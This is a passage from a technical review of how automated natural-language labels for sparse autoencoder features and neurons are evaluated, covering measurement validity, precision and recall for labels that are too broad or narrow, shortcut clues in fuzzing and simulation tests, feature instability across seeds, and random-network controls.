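| The explainer sees more snippets | "stop after don't or won't" | The label is more accurate about inputs. |
| The explainer sees which words the feature promotes | "makes 'until' more likely" | The label is accurate about an effect, and "until" happens to appear in both activating texts. |
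| Researchers use another autoencoder, whose closest feature is active only on "don't stop" | "don't stop" | The feature is easier to describe. |
| A stronger model does the scoring | Unchanged | The scorer is more skilled. |

The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations. In the second row, the label doesn't even mention what activates the feature.

The distinction between inputs and effects matters most for steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, be useful for steering sentiment, or contribute to the model's own decision about sentiment, and that each claim needs a different test. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example from Gemma 2 9B. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. A statistical method selected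 39 features whose activations were associated with the model's answers on similar tasks. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

The researchers chose this example afterwards as an illustration, but they also prove a general result. Ordinary texts show only how the output changes along the directions in which activations normally vary, whereas steering can push activations in other directions. Two models could therefore give identical results on every text in a sample and still respond differently to the same intervention. Some researchers now score the two kinds of accuracy separately. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), a label passes the input test if texts that a model writes to fit the label activate the feature more, on average, than neutral texts do. It passes the output test if a judge can use it to pick out the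 texts that the subject model produced with the feature amplified.

A label's score is only an indirect measure of how easy the feature is to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) argues that choices made in writing the labels can influence the result. It proposes evaluating features without labels, for example by asking a model to find the one text in a group that doesn't belong. If the model does this easily but the feature's label scores badly, the problem is more likely to lie with the explainer that wrote the label than with the feature.

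Cronbach and Meehl's paper describes how psychologists used to measure empathy by having a judge observe someone briefly and then predict that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores partly depended on how the judge tended to see people in general, so they weren't evidence of insight into a particular person. Similarly, a simulator may predict high activations on nouns and low ones on punctuation for almost any label, which will raise scores for some features and lower them for others.

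An explainer's skill is irrelevant to someone comparing autoencoders, but it is what someone comparing explainers wants to measure. Van der Ben and colleagues found that scores varied more with choices about the procedure (the collection of texts, the random choice of activating examples, the explainer and the paraphrasing of the label) than between autoencoders of three sizes.

Cronbach and Meehl's discussion of coaching is also relevant to explainers that researchers train on high-scoring labels. If coaching raises pupils' scores on an intelligence test, the higher scores are valid only if the pupils also do better at school. Similarly, training an explainer is a real improvement only if its labels become more accurate, not just better suited to the simulator.

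### Why exact activations are not enough

Psychologists need all this because they can't observe anxiety directly. Researchers studying a model can record a feature's activation on any token with almost no measurement error. They can also run any text through the model as often as they like, while psychologists can't test a person without limit. If a label claimed only that a feature was active on 200 particular tokens, checking the recordings for those tokens would be enough to validate it.

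A label makes a more general claim than the recorded activations do, and it uses a concept that they don't contain. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that translates English into Spanish and has to choose a gender for "the doctor". Suppose that in its training data all doctors are men and all men are doctors, and that one neuron causes the model to choose the masculine "el". The labels "doctor" and "male" fit every recorded activation equally well. If "doctor" is right, the model infers gender from profession, which may be an undesirable bias. If "male" is right, the neuron represents the person's gender and there is no bias in this step. A sentence about a male nurse or a female doctor would help to decide between the labels, but more sentences of the same kind as the training data would not, however exact the recordings.

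Cronbach and Meehl describe the same difficulty in intelligence testing. A psychologist finds that scores on vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and similarities tests are all correlated, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Scores on a wooden-block puzzle with mimed instructions then turn out to correlate strongly with the others. The earlier observations were correct, but the summary was wrong about a task the psychologist hadn't yet tried. A label also summarizes a partial sample, and several different summaries usually fit the same sample.

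Exact activations make labels easier to test, but researchers still have to choose tests that fit what the label describes. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a grammatical feature should respond to the same contrast when the words change, but a feature for a particular word need not. If a feature stops responding when "walked" is replaced with "strolled", that is evidence against the label "past-tense verbs" but not against "the word walked".

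### Whether the features exist

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a much simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test results. On this view, Messick and others are too concerned with meaning and correlation, when the important questions are about existence and causes. A network of sensible correlations can't make a test valid if the attribute doesn't exist.

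This is a serious problem for labels, because it isn't clear that autoencoder features exist in the relevant sense. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed for the starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with one in another so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each.

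Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on a small model, Pythia 160M, and found that only 42% of the features were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Shared features had better labels on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. The label "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" had a detection score of 0.865, although the feature's similarity to its counterpart in the second autoencoder was just 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model really uses.

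The instability varies a good deal between studies. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of features matched across seeds in an autoencoder with only 15 features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. The first study's higher figure probably reflects its smaller dictionary, its looser definition of a match, which used only the decoder, and its different model.

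Removing the features that kept reappearing damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable features. The recurring features were also 4.5 times as likely to have a perfect label score. Their labels were more often about phrases or broader meanings, while the labels of unstable features tended to be about fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Given only the label, GPT-5 was right 88% of the time about whether a feature was stable. A label score is therefore some evidence that a feature is reproducible, but the Supreme Court example shows how weak that evidence can be in a single case.

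Unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but as a group they occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise either. For example, suppose one autoencoder learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). The directions within each set are at right angles, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Yet the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is ⅔, or about 0.67, so none of the features match at a threshold of 0.7.

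How damaging this is depends on what the label is used to claim. Suppose the claim is that a certain unit in a certain autoencoder is active on country names in Supreme Court citations. The autoencoder computes that unit's activation for every token, so the claim can be true whether or not another seed would produce the same unit. A neuron is part of the subject model itself, so retraining an autoencoder has no bearing on it. But people often want to make the stronger claim that the subject model represents country names in citations as a distinct concept. For that, the attribute has to exist outside one autoencoder, and a high score is not enough to show that it does. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) likewise holds that automated scores measure the quality of an explanation and can't separate genuine features from spurious patterns. For the unstable features in GPT-2,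 the most defensible claim is about the region they share, with each label describing one of many possible ways to divide it.

Borsboom and colleagues' requirement about causes applies even to the modest claim. If a label's accuracy determines its score, changing only the accuracy should change the score. Researchers can check this by editing a label and scoring it again. A test without near misses would fail this check, because correcting a label that is too broad would not change the score.

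### Measurement theory in machine learning

Interpretability researchers had called for stricter testing before they adopted terms from psychology. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised the field for relying on intuition. One of their examples was saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a network's decision. Other researchers had found that many saliency methods produced almost the same map after they replaced the network's trained weights with random ones.

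In 2025 and 2026, machine-learning researchers borrowed more directly from measurement theory, mostly to evaluate models' capabilities and behavior. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem. Their four-level framework distinguishes a broad concept, its precise definition, the instrument that measures it and the resulting measurements. For labels, the broad concept might be a "good label", the definition might be accuracy about which web texts activate the feature, and the instrument might be a detection test. Much of the confusion over label scores comes from skipping the definition. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) tests whether AI can help people write such definitions.

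Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 language models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. The scores were moderately reliable, and scores on different questionnaires were correlated in the ways that theory predicts. But the scores didn't match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women, and for sexism and racism the correlation between scores and behaviour was negative. Similarly, a label's detection and fuzzing scores could agree with each other and still be a poor guide to what the feature does.

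*AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a procedure that would suit labels. It uses language models to generate ways of scoring AI outputs, then checks the scores with ideas from Borsboom and colleagues and from the professional standards for psychological testing. Sensitivity is the share of deliberately worsened outputs that score lower than the originals. Stability is 1 minus the average change in score after edits that shouldn't matter, such as rephrasing. For a label, the worsened version might omit a condition such as "after don't or won't", and the harmless edit might be a paraphrase, which van der Ben and colleagues have already tried.

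## Labels that are too broad or too narrow

A label for the "stop" feature is too broad if the explainer leaves out "after don't or won't", and too narrow if it adds a condition that the feature doesn't have. The label's score should fall in both cases, but whether it does depends on the scoring formula and the test texts. With some common combinations of formula and texts, one of the two errors barely lowers the score.

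### Precision and recall

A label divides tokens into those that fit it and those that don't, so researchers can judge it the way they would judge a spam filter. The feature's recorded activity is the truth and the label gives the prediction. A token on which the feature is active counts as a true positive (TP) if it fits the label and a false negative (FN) if it doesn't. A token on which the feature is inactive counts as a false positive (FP) if it fits the label and a true negative (TN) if it doesn't. Four common measures use these counts:

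recall = TP / (TP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

intersection-over-union (IoU) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Recall is the share of the feature's activating tokens that the label covers, so a label that is too narrow has low recall. Precision is the share of covered tokens that activate the feature, so a label that is too broad has low precision. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens that are both activating and covered, divided by the number that are either. Since F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), F1 and IoU rank labels in the same order.

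Some papers instead treat the feature as a detector for the concept the label names. This swaps precision and recall, so "high precision" in one paper can mean the same as "high recall" in another.

The choice of measure matters most for rare features. Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens in a million. A broad label covers those 100 and 100 others. A narrow label covers 50 of the 100 and nothing else.

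| Measure | Broad label | Narrow label |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.5 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy | 0.9999 | 0.99995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.99995 | 0.75 |

The broad label's balanced accuracy is almost perfect, even though half of the tokens that fit the label don't activate the feature. Only 100 of the 999,900 inactive tokens are false positives, so the label correctly rejects 99.99% of inactive tokens. The four-text "stop" test caught the broad label only because one of its two negatives was "bus stop". In ordinary text, very few of the negatives are near misses like that.

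A typical detection test is much smaller than a million tokens. If it contained 100 activating examples and 100 random non-activating ones, the chance that it included any of the broad label's mistakes would be only about 1%. The label would usually get a perfect score. Switching to F1 would not help, because precision on those 200 examples would also be 1.

A label that makes no mistakes on 100 random negatives may still have low precision in ordinary text. Its true error rate on negatives is probably below 3%, but for a feature that is active on one token in 10,000, an error rate of 3% would mean about 300 false positives for every true positive.

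### Testing the formulas

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tests which scoring formulas detect both labels that are too broad and labels that are too narrow. It first puts the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies in a single notation. Each score is a function of two lists: a, the feature's activation on each input, and c, how well each input fits the label according to human raters, existing annotations or a model. The studies differ in the function, the source of c, the dataset, and whether an input is a whole text, a single token or part of an image.

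In one popular check, people look at the inputs that activate a feature most and say whether the label fits them. This measures only recall, since nobody tries the label on other inputs, so it can miss labels that are too broad. In the paper's example, a neuron is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" has a recall of 1, the same as the correct label "pet". Precision alone can miss labels that are too narrow, and it gives "dog" the same perfect score as "pet". IoU penalizes both errors, giving 1 to "pet", 0.67 to "dog" and 0.5 to "animal".

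The researchers turned this idea into two tests, both starting with a list c that describes the neuron well. The missing-labels test changes a random half of the positive entries to zero, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positives until their number about doubles, which imitates a label that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. A formula passed if its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by more than 0.001 in more than 90% of cases on both tests. The researchers ran the tests on neurons and trained probes from image and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

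Five of the 18 formulas passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. Cosine similarity is like correlation but does not subtract the averages first, so it changes if every activation rises by the same amount. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, applies when c contains graded ratings. It summarizes precision and recall across every possible cut-off between "fits" and "doesn't fit".

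The first two numeric columns below give the share of real neurons and probes for which the score fell. The last column comes from a separate test on neurons whose function is known.

| Formula | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.877 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.867 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.841 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
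| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.814 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.804 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.798 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.722 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.672 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.661 |

Most of the failures occur because the neurons are rarely active. When the simulated neurons were active on more than 10% of inputs, every formula except recall passed the extra-labels test. As activity became rarer, the difference between the scores of the correct label and the broad one shrank towards zero for the formulas that failed. The same happens in the million-token example, where doubling the label's coverage lowers balanced accuracy by only 0.00005. This is a particular problem for autoencoder features, because they are trained to activate rarely.

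Labels that are too broad usually cover related extra inputs rather than random ones, as "animal" does for a neuron that responds to dogs. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got almost the same results. They regard the tests as a minimum requirement, so a formula that passes both may still have other flaws.

### Why top-and-random sampling hides broad labels

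OpenAI's 2023 simulation score used correlation, which passes both tests, but calculated it on a mix of top-activating and random inputs. To imitate this, Oikarinen's team took 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and 25 at random. Adding extra labels lowered the correlation in only 60% of cases with this mix, compared with 99.9% with uniform sampling.

For the rare feature, the correlation with the broad label is 0.71 over the full million tokens. Suppose the test instead uses 25 tokens on which the feature is active and 25 random ones. The label is right about all 25 active tokens, and there is only about a 0.25% chance that the random tokens include any of the 100 that the label wrongly covers. If they include none, the correlation is 1, the same as for the correct label. With so many strong activations in the sample, the correlation behaves much like recall.

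OpenAI's version is probably somewhat better than this imitation suggests. It scores every token, and even a top excerpt contains many tokens on which the neuron is inactive, so a label that wrongly covers them loses points. But an excerpt that contains "don't stop" will rarely also contain "bus stop", so a label can still be too broad without losing points.

### Neurons with known functions

The last column of the table comes from a more direct comparison. Each neuron in the final layer of an image classifier corresponds to one class, so its correct label is known in advance. The researchers scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label, then used an AUPRC again to measure whether the correct pairs had the highest scores. A formula gets 1 if every correct pair outscores every incorrect one, while random guessing gets close to 0 because so few pairs are correct. The comparison covered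 five models, including both image and language models.

Correlation scored highest, at 0.877, but top-and-random sampling reduced its score to 0.661, slightly below recall alone. Part of the drop may be due to having only 50 inputs. Even so, researchers using this sampling method to choose between labels would choose wrongly more often.

The results separate the other formulas less clearly. F1 passed both earlier tests and balanced accuracy failed one, but their scores here are nearly the same (0.814 and 0.798). This may be because most of the wrong candidates named something quite different from the correct class, whereas labels that are too broad or too narrow are wrong in subtler ways. F1 also ignores how strongly a neuron is active once it passes the cut-off, which might explain why correlation did better. The neurons were also unusually clean cases, because the classifier was trained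 to make each one respond to a single class.

### How the choice of texts hides part of a feature

A metric counts mistakes only on the texts in the test. Explainers often receive only the texts with the highest activations. Paulo and colleagues found that this tends to produce concise labels that miss part of what the feature responds to, while examples from the whole activation range produce labels that cover more of it. If the scorer also receives only top examples, a label like "the Golden Gate Bridge", which fits mainly the strongest activations, will appear to have a recall close to 1. The test must include texts with lower activations to show that the label is too narrow for the feature as a whole.

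The collection of texts can have a similar effect. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) described this before language models wrote labels. The researchers studied neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, using one activation for each sentence. For neuron 221, the sentences from the website Quora that activated it most were all questions about the meaning of a song. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages were about events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels described someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket. Three people who had each looked at a different collection would have written confident labels with nothing in common.

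The team then examined 25 randomly chosen neurons. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' top-activating sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But across four collections of text, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. The annotators could see which collection the sentences came from, which may have influenced the patterns they noticed but can't explain the difference between top-activating and random sentences within a collection.

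Random directions in BERT's activation space gave much the same result as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets of top sentences. A clear theme among a neuron's top sentences was therefore no evidence that the neuron had a special meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these patterns to BERT placing each collection of sentences in its own region of the activation space, with similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, but which sentences these are depends on the collection.

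Autoencoder features differ in many ways from BERT's sentence-level neurons, so the figure of 2.5 patterns doesn't apply to them. The advice to use more than one collection of text still applies, because a label based on Quora alone might have high precision and recall on Quora but miss most of what activates the neuron elsewhere.

Some features have several meanings even within one collection of texts. If citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text each accounted for a quarter of the activations of Bricken and colleagues' polysemantic neuron, the label "Korean text" would have a recall of at most 0.25, however precise it was. If the Korean texts also had the highest activations, the explainer might receive no examples of the other three kinds. Oikarinen and colleagues consider a label too narrow if it gives only one of a neuron's meanings. A vaguer label such as "structured or conversational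 text" might cover all four, but it would also fit many texts that don't activate the neuron.

### Similar texts that do not activate the feature

One remedy is to choose negatives that are hard to tell apart from the positives. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that resemble the activating ones but leave the feature inactive. For the "stop" feature, such a search should find "bus stop" far more often than random sampling would. McCann (2026) says in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* that using such negatives corrects a bias towards recall in detection tests.

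Ma's team also changed the explainer to divide each label into components, so that a label can express several meanings, and to refine the label over several rounds with a tree-based method. They report that both changes improved the labels and that their harder negatives exposed biases in existing methods.

A score on hard negatives depends on how hard they are. Suppose the broad label from the million-token example wrongly accepts 10 of 100 similar-looking negatives. Its balanced accuracy on this test is 0.95, but that number can't be compared with a score on random negatives and doesn't estimate precision in ordinary text.

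To estimate precision, researchers would need to know how common such near misses are. If the million tokens contain 1,000 similar-looking negatives and the 100 in the test are a random sample of them, the 10 mistakes imply about 100 in total. With 100 true positives, the estimated precision is 0.5, which is correct. The test required only 100 negatives, but the estimate assumes that the label makes no mistakes on the remaining 998,900 inactive tokens. Testing a random sample of those could reveal whether it makes many.

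Another way to find mistakes is to have a model write new texts that fit the label and check whether they activate the feature. This works well for catching labels that are too broad. If a feature activates on "don't stop" and "won't stop", a model given the label "the word stop" will soon write about a bus stop, which doesn't activate it. But labels that are too narrow can still score well. The label "stop after don't" produces only texts that activate the feature, so the test doesn't reveal that the label leaves out "won't stop". Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated texts and recall on existing ones, then combining the two.

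### Separate measures for different mistakes

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) keeps its measures separate to help diagnose what is wrong with a label. Three measures concern the inputs that activate a feature, and a fourth, faithfulness, concerns the feature's effects on the output.

The first, clarity, compares the feature's activations on texts that a model wrote to fit the label with its activations on ordinary texts. If P is the probability that a generated text activates the feature more than an ordinary one, clarity is |2P − 1|. It is 0 when the two groups' activations are indistinguishable and 1 when they separate completely.

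Responsiveness and purity use existing texts. In the main experiments, GPT-4o mini rated at least 500 texts for each feature. A tenth had top activations, and the rest came from lower in the activation range. The rating was 0 if the concept in the label was absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present. The researchers discarded the texts rated 1. Responsiveness applies the clarity formula to the remaining two groups. Purity is an average precision, which is high when the texts with the highest activations consistently fit the label.

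Purity uses the reverse direction described earlier, treating whether a text fits the label as the truth and the feature's activation as the prediction. A label that describes only one of a feature's meanings therefore gets low purity, because many strongly activating texts don't fit it. Such a label has low recall in the terms used for the "stop" feature.

The paper gives examples of how the measures work together. One feature is active on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is just "belt". Clarity is low, presumably because the model writes about ordinary belts. Responsiveness and purity are high, probably because few of the existing texts mention other kinds of belts, so this part of the test has the same gap as a detection test with random negatives. Another label captures only the main concept of a feature with several meanings, so its purity is low. A third label is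 so broad that both responsiveness and purity are low.

Simulation scores missed some of these problems. Puri and colleagues examined the labels that Choi and colleagues had selected for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Puri's team wrote new labels for the same neurons, which scored slightly lower on clarity but much higher on responsiveness and purity. They attribute the difference to the original explainer having been trained to write labels with high simulation scores.

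*FADE* also compares its labels with Neuronpedia's for 1,000 features from a Google autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Its labels scored higher on average for clarity (0.57 against 0.43), responsiveness (0.78 against 0.67) and purity (0.69 against 0.60). These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the team had used *FADE* to refine the prompt for its own explainer. Increasing the number of activating texts in the prompt from 5 to 50 raised clarity from 0.56 to 0.60 and purity from 0.67 to 0.71. Increasing the number of solved examples from 0 to 20 raised clarity from 0.53 to 0.61.

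Discarding the texts rated 1 makes the scores less noisy, because models agreed least on that rating. GPT-4o mini matched the larger GPT-4o on only 45% of those texts, compared with 93% of the texts where GPT-4o found the concept absent. But some of the discarded texts may be near misses that would show where a label is too broad or too narrow.

Precise labels were harder to write for a larger dictionary. When Puri and colleagues moved from an autoencoder with about 16,000 features to one with about 65,000, the clarity of their own labels fell from 0.57 to 0.46, and that of Neuronpedia's labels fell from 0.43 to 0.29. Purity fell by only 0.03 and 0.04, respectively. The researchers suggest that a larger dictionary divides concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the explainer to describe the exact concept. That would produce labels like "belt", which are close to the right idea but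 too broad.

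## High scores without a correct label

A label can score well even when it is entirely wrong, rather than just too broad or too narrow, if the scorer can find the answers some other way. Researchers check for this with controls, which repeat the test without the thing that is supposed to produce the score. For example, a scorer's 0.85 is weak evidence that the label is right if a rule that ignores the label gets 0.9. Researchers can also label features from an untrained network. If those labels score 0.85 too, the score is weak evidence that a trained network has learned anything.

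The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, so each feature gets one written for another feature. Like Paulo and colleagues' random labels, this tests whether a particular scorer relies on the label. A rule that never uses the label tests the items, by showing how much of a score can come from the way researchers built them.

### Clues in the fuzzing tests

Chen looked for rules that work without the explanation in the test data of several public pipelines. The largest set was Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 random features from GPT-2 Small. Each activating text is a window of 17 tokens cut around the feature's strongest activation. In 91.3% of them, the peak is on the ninth token, the centre, and the marks nearly always include it. In the non-activating texts, the code chooses tokens to mark at random but resets the random-number generator to the same seed each time, so the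 marks fall in the same places in text after text and almost never on the centre.

The rule "yes if the centre token is marked" has a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on these tests, while the language models that scored them averaged 0.838. A rule based only on the number of marks scores 0.969, because non-activating texts have more marks, 3.6 on average against 1.9 in activating texts. In an activating text, the code marks only tokens with at least 30% of the text's maximum activation. In a non-activating text, it marks as many tokens as are active, even weakly, in the average activating text.

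Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code and had to infer which version the site had used. The reconstruction is reliable for the activating texts and for the number of marks, but the positions in the non-activating texts depend on the inferred seed. If those positions were random, 3.6 marks would land on the centre of about a fifth of the 17-token texts. The centre rule's expected score would then be 0.880, and it would beat the models on only 523 of the 1,001 tests. The count rule doesn't depend on the seed, so it is the stronger evidence.

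Longer windows removed the first clue but not the second. Neuronpedia's newer tests for Gemma 2 2B use 127-token windows in which the peak can be anywhere. On these tests, the centre rule scored 0.552, while the count rule scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the models. These scores come from just 27 tests of 12 features.

EleutherAI's delphi library no longer centres its windows by default, but it always marks position 24 (counting from 0) in a 32-token non-activating text. Only 4.3% of activating texts have a mark there. A scorer could therefore ignore the label, answer yes whenever position 24 is unmarked, and be right for 95.7% of activating texts and all non-activating texts, a balanced accuracy of 0.978.

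Chen proves a general limit on rules of this kind:

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference in how often any property of the marks occurs between activating and non-activating texts. For the mark at position 24, the difference is 0.957, which gives the same 0.978. If researchers drew the marks for both groups from the same distribution, TV would be 0 and no rule based on marks could be expected to score above 0.5. Chen derived this remedy but didn't build a test with it.

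The delphi library draws its test texts and the explainer's examples with the same seed, which is why the two overlap. Suppose a label only listed the phrases in the 10 of 50 activating test texts that the explainer had already seen, and fitted no other text. The scorer would accept those 10 and reject every non-activating text, for a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.2 + 1) = 0.6 instead of the 0.5 that a label that doesn't generalize should get.

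This does not prove that the models used the clues. For 50 of the GPT-2 features, Chen found 16 items per scorer on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer. The three scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating texts with an unmarked centre and rejected all 5 non-activating texts with a marked centre. They were somewhat more accurate on features where the count rule did better, either because the number of marks influenced them or because those features may be easier. The models could have scored 0.838 without using the clues, but the score alone is not evidence that they did.

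### Splitting a simulation score

OpenAI's simulation sets mix top-activating excerpts with random ones, so a simulator can also score fairly well by predicting more activity in the top excerpts, even without identifying which tokens activate the neuron. In OpenAI's files, each neuron's five top excerpts come first. Chen tried predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every other token. On 400 neurons, this gave an average score of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 wasn't given the order of the excerpts, so it can't have used this rule. Chen also devised the rule after looking at the data, but the result shows how high a simulator can score by recognising the top excerpts alone.

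To separate the two kinds of success, Chen splits the correlation into a part within excerpts and a part between them:

r = r_w·√(1−η²)·√(1−η̂²) + r_b·η·η̂

η² is the share of the variation in real activations that comes from differences between excerpt averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predicted activations. r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each one's excerpt average. r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted excerpt averages, weighted by excerpt length. The formula holds because each activation is its excerpt's average plus a deviation, and the deviations in an excerpt sum to zero, so the products of averages and deviations cancel.

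The six-token example from "How labels are scored" shows the split. The real activations in its two excerpts were (0, 0, 9) and (0, 0, 3), and the broad label led to predictions of (0, 8, 8) and (0, 0, 8). The real averages are 3 and 1, so the variation between excerpts is 6 out of a total of 66, and η = 0.30. For the predictions, η̂ = 0.33. The within-excerpt correlation r_w is 0.56, and r_b is 1 because the first excerpt has the higher average in both the real and predicted activations. The within-excerpt part is 0.50 and the between-excerpt part is 0.10, which add up to the original score of 0.60.

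If a simulator predicts the same value for every token in an excerpt, the first part is zero and η̂ is 1. The score is then r_b·η, which can't exceed η. In the example, predicting 3 throughout the first excerpt and 1 throughout the second would score 0.30 without distinguishing any token from its neighbours. Across the 400 neurons η averaged 0.288, so predictions of this kind could in principle score well above GPT-4's score.

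The split also changes the comparison between GPT-4 and Jev, the commercial model that scored 0.197 on the same labels. Jev led by 0.037, and about 0.027 of that came from the part between excerpts, which reflects how well a model recognises which excerpts were active. Jev was also slightly better at picking out tokens. Chen found no lead in rank correlation.

### Testing without the clues

A simulator can also score well on Neuronpedia's short snippets by guessing that a feature is most active at the centre. Predicting 1 there and 0 elsewhere gave an average score of 0.732 on the 500 features. Jev, which had the labels, averaged 0.478 on the 49 features that Chen used for comparison. Chen first tried to remove this positional clue by joining four snippets into one passage, but the peaks were still at the centre of each snippet. A rule that predicted activity at those centres scored 0.496,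 while Jev scored 0.476.

The next attempt used ordinary web text. For each of the 49 features, Chen cut 64-token windows around five places where the feature was active, putting the active token at a random position in each, and added five random windows. (Chen had to include the special marker that begins a document when computing activations, because leaving it out reduced the median correlation with Neuronpedia's recorded values from 0.978 to 0.082 on the stored snippets.) Guessing the same position for every feature now scored at most 0.015.

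Jev scored 0.331 on these windows with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from within windows, so Jev was mostly identifying which tokens were active, not just which passages. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the right labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Clean tests of this kind are therefore possible, and labels help models predict activations.

The old tests may also have ranked features reasonably well. Before running the comparison, Chen wrote down a criterion for harm, which was that Jev's scores on the old snippets would correlate more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's scores on the clean windows. The criterion wasn't met, as the rank correlation was 0.512 with the centre rule and 0.732 with the clean windows. The old scores were inflated, since 44 of the 49 features scored lower on clean windows, though the clean windows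 also differed from the old snippets in length and in their mix of active and inactive text.

This is only modest reassurance, because it concerns one scorer and 49 features. When Chen tried the criterion on artificial rankings, the criterion detected harm only when the position of the peak made up more than half of the mixture. Scorers that learn from such data may be more vulnerable. Chen trained a small model on snippets from 360 features to predict where features are active. On new features, a version trained without labels did 83% as well as the version with labels. The version with labels lost 63% of its score on clean windows.

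### Networks that have learned nothing

Even when a scorer relies on an accurate label, the score may reveal little about what the subject model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because the researchers had run so many statistical tests that some gave positive results by chance. The paper recommends a similar check for neural networks by running the whole analysis on a network with random weights and comparing the results.

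Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for feature labels in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they trained autoencoders on the normal model, three randomised versions and a control that feeds the model noise. The randomised versions differ partly in their embeddings, the lists of numbers a model looks up for each token before its first layer.

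| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Normal | Normal |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix | Random in the same way |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Random in the same way | Normal |
| Noise control | Normal | New random numbers every time a token appears |

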